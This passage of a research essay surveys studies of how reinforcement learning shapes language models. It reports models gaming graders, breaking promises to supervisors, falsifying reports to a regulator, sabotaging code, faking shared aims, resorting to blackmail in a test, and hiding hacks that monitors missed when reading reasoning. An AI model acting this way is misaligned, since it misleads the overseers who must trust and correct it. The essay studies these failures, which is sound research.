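p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the share of rollouts that involve reward-seeking, s is their average reward, and l is the average reward of the other rollouts, which use skills specific to the task. Reward-seeking becomes more common while s is greater than l. Both kinds of rollout improve with practice, and the more common kind gets more of it.

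On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it earns more reward from the start and the task-specific skill improves slowly. It can also win without that advantage if it improves fast enough. Adding tasks changes the outcome when reward-seeking transfers between tasks better than task-specific skills do.

For example, suppose reward-seeking rollouts pass 60% of the time, while other rollouts start at 30% and improve with practice. Reward-seeking carries over fully between tasks, and the other skills don't carry over at all. On one task, reward-seeking that starts in 1% of rollouts hardly spreads before the task-specific skill overtakes it. By a rough hand calculation, reward-seeking would take over first with about 120 tasks, or about 1,200 if it started in 0.1% of rollouts. The essay reports a similar pattern, with a nearly straight line when the number of tasks needed is plotted against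 the starting probability on logarithmic scales.

In this calculation, every task gets a full share of training. If the total amount of training is fixed, adding tasks doesn't make reward-seeking spread faster, but it leaves less practice for each task-specific skill. Reward-seeking can still outcompete those skills if the run is long enough.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about what carries over between tasks. One reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well but isn't reward-seeking. Varied tasks should favour any broadly useful skill, including the ones developers want. Another reader suggested that reward-seeking might depend on task-specific skill, since knowing what a grader rewards doesn't help a model that can't do the task. The essay assumes that the two improve independently, which it calls probably unrealistic. It proposes testing its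 model on small language models in which researchers can measure how well each skill carries over.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* presents a more general framework for measuring training pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published the paper in December 2026 and report verifying the framework on several models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Measuring the pressures separately could help developers identify which part of their training to change.

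### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that does what they intend. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changed what models believed about their graders. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training.

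The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. For example, if the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

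The documents described only what people or graders preferred, so they gave the models no examples of model behaviour to imitate. Putting the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but models often recognise such prompts as tests. In one example, GPT-5.5 did what the user wanted because it suspected that the conflict between user and grader was a test.

Describing only one party's preference didn't work either. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. The final method therefore always described two parties with opposing preferences.

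To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each model had learnt to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack its rewards. Its gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account of the study, reports that a second hacking model changed far less, but had also learnt to hack less thoroughly.

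On average across 14 coding evaluations, later o3 checkpoints tended to side more with the grader, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little during training.

The team then tested honesty with a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but could complete the task only by using it. In each version of the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership had opposite preferences.

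| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which a model could avoid a penalty by falsifying reports to a regulator. When the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents, which suggests that it may already have assumed that graders reward completion.

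### Could greater capability explain the trend?

The two copies of a checkpoint differ only in their training documents, so the difference in their behaviour shows that the documents had an effect. The comparison between early and late checkpoints is much weaker evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning, because it comes from a single training run in which the model also learnt many other things.

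A more capable model may be better at understanding what a grader is or at applying what it has read to a programming task. Højmark and colleagues found that models did not reliably recall the documents in some test environments. If later checkpoints recalled them more often, the gap would grow even if the models' priorities stayed the same.

The results for other parties count against a general improvement of this kind, which should have widened those gaps too. But they don't rule out a better understanding of graders in particular, since a model in reinforcement learning has far more opportunity to learn about graders than about European law. The hacking version of gpt-oss-120b is stronger evidence against the capability explanation, because the training that widened its gap was meant to teach it to cheat, not to make it more generally capable.

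In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed their graders in their written reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts. These rates are so close that a developer who relied on them could easily miss a difference in behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

Anthropic has looked for such beliefs in the internal activity of Claude Fable 5. According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, the model distinguished between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and this distinction became stronger during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is direct evidence that the model used the representation, but not that selection for reward strengthened it.

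In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the o3 result in a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* He or she applied the same method to published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is much less capable than o3, so this fits the capability explanation. It would also fit the selection explanation if Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to favour reward-seeking. A better test would train copies of one model on different numbers of tasks and compare them at the same level of ability.

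### From reward hacking to sabotage

Some habits spread to situations that were not part of training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an example in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in training documents or in the prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its models.

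The model learnt to hack, as expected, and also began to misbehave in other ways. In separate tests, it cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. As a coding agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage code, including the study's own.

The rewards did not target this other misbehaviour, which more likely spread through the weights that different behaviours share than by hitchhiking. A behaviour can hitchhike only if it occurs alongside what earns the reward, and most of these behaviours had little opportunity to occur in a coding exercise. The Price equation can't separate these two routes. If researchers apply it to the test prompts, it counts any increase in sabotage as selection, whatever the cause.

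The best evidence about the cause comes from a further experiment in which the training prompts told the model that hacking was acceptable. The model still learnt to hack, but the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared. Greater capability or more practice at hacking can't easily explain the misbehaviour, because the model that mostly avoided it had both. The misbehaviour seems to depend on whether the model learns to hack as a form of wrongdoing or as something it has permission to do. However, Højmark and colleagues note that such prompts can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

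The experiment is less informative about how often ordinary training would have this result, because MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model about the hacks in advance. This made the hacks more likely to appear in early rollouts. A model without this information might have discovered them much later or not at all.

Good behaviour can generalise too. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning that rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover. The improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. This suggests that the broad effects of reinforcement learning depend on what it rewards.

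### Traits from earlier training

Some unwanted traits in a finished model may not come from reinforcement learning. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example responses) but not reinforcement learning. Unlike the models they compared it with, it still expressed negative emotions, got confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

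The blackmail and the confusion about dates came largely from the teacher model that wrote the example responses. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with ones from a different teacher removed both traits, but deleting those prompts did not. Engels and Nanda don't know exactly which features of the examples pass the traits on.

A trait may have been common before selection began, so finding it afterwards doesn't show that selection produced it. The o3 study partly avoids this problem by comparing checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run, although earlier training could still explain why its first checkpoint already favoured the grader in some tests. Even when a trait clearly grows during reinforcement learning, its growth may depend heavily on how common the trait was at the start. In Geodesic's toy model, for example, the initially more common of two equally rewarded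 strategies comes to dominate.

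## Experiments that keep the reward and change the search method

Running a different search method on the same reward can help show whether a model learnt a shortcut because its training missed a higher-reward strategy or because the reward favours the shortcut. Another search may avoid the shortcut in the first case, but any sufficiently good search should find it in the second.

The amount of reward that each search obtains matters too, because a search that learns nothing will also avoid every shortcut.

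| Outcome of the new search | Its reward, compared with the old search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | Higher | The old search got stuck |
| No shortcut | Lower | The new search may just be weaker |
| Same shortcut | Similar | The reward probably favours the shortcut |

Two similar searches can get stuck in the same place, so finding the same shortcut with two very different searches is stronger evidence that the reward favors it. If the shortcut and the sound method earn the same reward, the outcome depends on where each search starts and how it moves.

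Mesh Learning and choosing a safer curriculum both keep the reward and change the search mildly, but they still train a model on its own sampled outputs. Other experiments have changed the search more drastically.

### Novelty search

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes a new search method that ignored the score when choosing parents. The task was to evolve small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The ordinary search favoured networks with high scores, meaning those whose robots finished close to the goal. Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal, so a robot could score well by driving into one and staying there. In the harder maze, the only way to the goal passed through areas with much lower scores.

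Novelty search instead favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones:

1. Run each network and record its behaviour, in this case the robot's final position.
2. Compare this with the behaviour of the current population and with an archive of past behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared.
3. Calculate the candidate's novelty, which is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours.
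4. Choose the most novel candidates as parents, and add any that exceed a set threshold to the archive.
5. Stop when a robot reaches the goal.

Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest predecessors, has a novelty of 2. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, at distances of 10, 11 and 12, has a novelty of 11. Novelty search ranks the second robot higher even if it is further from the goal.

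On the easier maze, novelty search reached the goal with about a third as many evaluations as the ordinary search. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, the ordinary search in three, and a search that chose parents at random in four, so selecting parents by score was no better than selecting them at random. Reaching the goal also earns the highest possible score, so the ordinary search failed to maximize the score, as the boat did in Boat Race.

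Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve it in a reasonable time. This definition is much looser than the one based on schema averages, which they did not calculate for their mazes.

Novelty search works best when the task allows only a limited range of behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the harder maze, robots could find endless new places to stop outside it, and novelty search rarely succeeded. The designer also has to decide which differences in behaviour count as novel. Final position was a good measure for a maze, but choosing it required some knowledge of the task.

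Later researchers often combined novelty with the score, for example by keeping the best candidate of each kind. Others solved deceptive problems without rewarding novelty, by splitting the objective into parts and selecting on each one separately.

A language model can produce an almost unlimited variety of text, so its search space is more like the open maze than the closed one. Searching for novelty would also do little to discourage reward hacking, since a new way to tamper with tests is as novel as a new way to solve the problem.

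### Random changes to the weights

GRPO samples different outputs from one set of weights, whereas evolution strategies (ES) try different sets of weights. Researchers had mostly used ES on networks with a few million weights or fewer, often with 10,000 or more altered copies of the network per update. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied ES to language models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 altered copies per update.

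Each copy starts with the current weights and adds a small random number to every one. It then answers a set of questions, always choosing the most likely next token, so any difference in reward comes from the weights. The algorithm subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, just as GRPO does for its advantages, but it compares altered models instead of answers to one prompt. The update is

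new weight = old weight + α × average of (normalised reward × random number)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose four copies have random numbers of +1, −1, +0.5 and −0.5 for one weight, and earn rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their normalised rewards are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the average product is 0.75 and the weight rises by 0.75α. By Jones's argument that each way of moving has its own landscape, ES and GRPO search different landscapes even when they use the same checker.

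Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Zhou and Li used to study narrowing. Every method evaluated the same total number of training questions. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, groups of 30 | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
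| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 30.9 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 49.9 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES outperformed PPO and GRPO on every model, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model and used the same ES settings throughout. The smallest model initially solved 0.1% of puzzles. At that rate, a group of 30 rollouts has about a 3% chance of including a correct answer, so GRPO rarely had a correct answer to reinforce.

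These results show a failure of search, because GRPO stopped well short of the available reward. They only indirectly support prediction 1, that more sampling and variety help when a shortcut earns less than the sound method, because there is no sign that GRPO was drawn to a shortcut. Groups of 30 raised accuracy by an average of 21.4 percentage points and groups of 8 by 21.3, although larger groups should be one way to get the benefit of more sampling. With the total number of evaluations fixed, larger groups probably meant fewer updates, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

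### Jagged rewards and short answers

Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES does better because rewards for final answers are jagged, meaning that a tiny change in the weights can turn a right answer into a wrong one. ES smooths out these jumps by averaging over many nearby sets of weights, while GRPO averages over many outputs from one set of weights, which doesn't necessarily smooth them out.

In a toy example, a model has a single weight, and the reward is 1 on a spike 0.1 units wide, 0.8 on a plateau 10 units wide, and 0 everywhere else. If the random changes to the weight have a standard deviation of 1, copies centred on the spike average a reward of about 0.04, while copies centred on the plateau average about 0.8. ES maximises this average, so its optimum is on the plateau even though the spike has the higher reward.

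Qiu and colleagues argue that reward hacks tend to be like the spike, because small changes to the weights usually spoil them. They also argue that sampling every token separately gives GRPO more chances to find, by chance, a single token that exploits the reward. They acknowledge that the jagged-reward explanation still lacks direct evidence. The explanation is plausible for a fragile trick, but a habit such as overwriting test files might survive small changes as well as honest programming does, and the sound method could even be the more fragile of the two.

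Their test of reward hacking trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers. The reward was

−|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

The shortest correct answer to the prompt "Name one primary color" was "Red". The reward depended only on length, so any three characters would have earned the maximum. Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times. The rewards in the table are on a different scale from the formula's, and the averages leave out runs that hacked the reward.

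| Method | Average reward | Drift from the original model (KL divergence) | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty of 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty of 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO, penalty of 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| ES, smaller random changes | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| ES, larger random changes | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

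When GRPO hacked the reward, the model answered with short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with ES never did this in eight runs, although ES had no penalty for drifting from the original model. ES earned about as much reward as GRPO, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the difference.

Nonsense earns the same reward as a correct answer of the same length, so ES could avoid the hack without losing reward. The result shows that the search method can affect which of two equally rewarded strategies a model learns. ES might still lead the model to a hack that earned more than answering correctly.

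The way ES chooses tokens may explain part of the difference. Lyu and colleagues found that a meaningless answer spreads only if the model writes it often enough during training. GRPO occasionally samples unlikely tokens, whereas an ES copy writes a meaningless answer only if that has become its most likely answer. Running ES with randomly sampled tokens would show how much of the difference this explains.

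### A comparison with equal computation

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave ES and GRPO equal computation, which allowed 32 altered copies of the model per update for ES and eight rollouts per prompt for GRPO. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six benchmarks. They trained a fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the harder DeepScaleR problems and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt, then in at least one of 32 attempts.

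| Model | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO did better with one attempt, but ES did better with 32. On Countdown, by contrast, ES did much better than GRPO with one attempt. The studies used different training tasks and matched the methods in different ways, so the size of ES's advantage depends on the setting.

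Ba and colleagues attribute the advantage at 32 attempts to variety among the altered copies. Suppose one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%. If each makes one attempt, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%. For two attempts by a single model with the same average success rate of 50%, the probability is 75%. Training produces one final model rather than a population, but Ba and colleagues prove that this model can keep the advantage, though only if the update preserves enough of the copies' success.

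During training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B's token entropy on another benchmark fell substantially under GRPO but changed little under ES. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not inevitably narrow a model's outputs. But ES also improved single-attempt accuracy less, and the model may have narrowed less only because it learnt less. Comparing the two methods at equal single-attempt accuracy would be fairer.

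Wen and colleagues' objection to pass@k, that it counts lucky guesses, also applies to these results. GPQA has only four options per question, so a model can improve its score over 32 attempts by varying its guesses. For Llama, GPQA accounts for almost half of ES's gain over the original model with 32 attempts. Guessing is less useful on Countdown, another of the six benchmarks, where ES clearly beat GRPO with only one of the three models.

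ES moved the weights about 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but most of the individual changes were small, and Ba and colleagues could undo them without losing much accuracy. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also compares the two methods and finds that they reach similar accuracy but change the weights differently. Distance between weights would therefore be a poor distance measure for fitness distance correlation (FDC), because much of that distance has little effect on what the model does.

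Larger models also needed fewer altered copies. After 300 updates, 16 copies gave almost the same reward as 64 for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but not for one with 0.5 billion. This fits Gan and Isola's measurements of random weight changes, the kind ES makes.

### Searching for better instructions

A search can also change the model's instructions instead of its weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) did this with an evolutionary method called GEPA, using three rewards with known faults. GEPA keeps a pool of system prompts, the general instructions a model receives before each task. In each round, it tries one prompt on a batch of tasks and shows the answers and rewards to a second, stronger model, which rewrites the prompt. If the new version gets a higher reward on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool. To preserve variety,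 GEPA only selects prompts for rewriting if they are the best in the pool on at least one validation task.

The model that carried out the tasks was Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each environment, the hack earned more than the intended behaviour:

- **Hinted MMLU** used multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint to a wrong answer. On those questions, only the hinted answer earned the reward.
- **Targeted Sycophancy** simulated users who asked about a delusional idea. Notes on earlier conversations showed whether the user trusted AI too much. The reward favoured agreeing with trusting users and giving sensible answers to sceptical ones.
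- **Word Chain** asked for a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair appeared in a common phrase, followed by a critique of the chain. The grader read the critique, so admitting a weakness could lower the reward.

The most successful prompts described these hacks openly. One for Hinted MMLU told the model to look for an answer in the question's metadata and use it. One for Targeted Sycophancy gave the model different strategies for users it classed as believers and sceptics. The best prompt for Word Chain told the model to call every connection valid and never express doubt. With the highest-scoring prompts, the model hacked in at least 92% of the cases where it could.

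Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same model with reinforcement learning, and it too learnt to hack in all three environments. The trained model's written reasoning often didn't mention the hack. In Word Chain, at similar hacking rates, a monitoring model found the hack in 93% of cases by reading the prompts from the main experiments, but in only 1% by reading the trained model's reasoning.

They then had another model delete the lines that encouraged hacking. In all three environments, hacking became less common and the true reward, which measures the intended behaviour, went up. The faulty reward went down. In Word Chain, hacking fell from 47% to 25% and the true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

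Half of the true reward in Word Chain is for including an honest critique, and the other half is for the chain itself. The chain's score, calculated by hand, fell only slightly, from about 0.25 before the deletion to 0.23 after. The improvement therefore came from restoring the critique.

The deletion worked less well in Word Chain when the editing model had only a general definition of reward hacking. Hacking fell only to 43%, because the editor did not identify an instruction to leave out the critique as a problem. A prompt could also encourage hacking indirectly. In Targeted Sycophancy, telling the model to use words such as "quantum" led it to support delusions with pseudoscience.

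In most of these experiments, Biddulph and Carroll asked the rewriting model to look for hacks. Without that request, GEPA still found the hack easily in Hinted MMLU, but in each of the other two environments only one run reached a hacking rate above 60%. The rewriting models seemed to avoid suggesting hacks, probably because of their own safety training. A higher reward is therefore not enough to lead every search to a shortcut. The search also has to try it, and here that depended on the model that proposed the changes.

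### Four searches for loopholes

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared more methods on the same rewards. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, including 32 based on real regulations with later amendments removed. A model proposed plans in response to prompts that did not ask for loopholes, and a simulator scored the outcomes. In one system, which rewarded cheap air travel, the model suggested buying a ticket with an extra leg and getting off early.

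All four methods used the same number of rollouts. The table shows the average share of known loopholes that each one found.

| Search method | Real regulations | Invented rules | The same rules in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| One large batch of samples, no training | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting, no training | 43% | 46% | 51% |

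Liu, Mou and colleagues emphasise that reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations. But the similarity of the results across search methods matters more for deciding whether the problem is a misled search or a faulty reward. Even a single batch of samples from the untrained model contained about half of the loopholes, so the peculiarities of reinforcement learning can't be the main reason the model found them. The exact percentages are less certain because language models both ran the simulations and judged which loopholes matched.

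In the reinforcement learning runs, each successful exploit led to a new rule against it, and plans that broke the new rule earned nothing. As in novelty search, this kept pushing the model towards different plans. Over longer runs, some later plans reused an exploit while complying with the wording of the rule against it. More generally, penalising the hacks that a detector catches can shift a model towards hacks that the detector misses.

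These results support prediction 2, that more sampling and variety bring a shortcut sooner if it earns at least as much as the sound method. The most direct evidence comes from Liu, Mou and colleagues, who reduced the randomness of sampling on three of the real regulations and saw the share of loopholes found fall from 70% to 57%. An entropy bonus, which should increase variety, made little difference. They counted the loopholes found by the end of training, but the prediction is about when hacking begins. The faulty-reward explanation fits the result equally well.

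Multiple-choice questions with hints could test the first two predictions together. In Soubki and colleagues' experiment, copying a hint earned less reward than doing the arithmetic, but in Hinted MMLU it earned more than answering correctly. If both predictions are right, larger groups or ES should reduce copying in the first case and make it appear sooner in the second.
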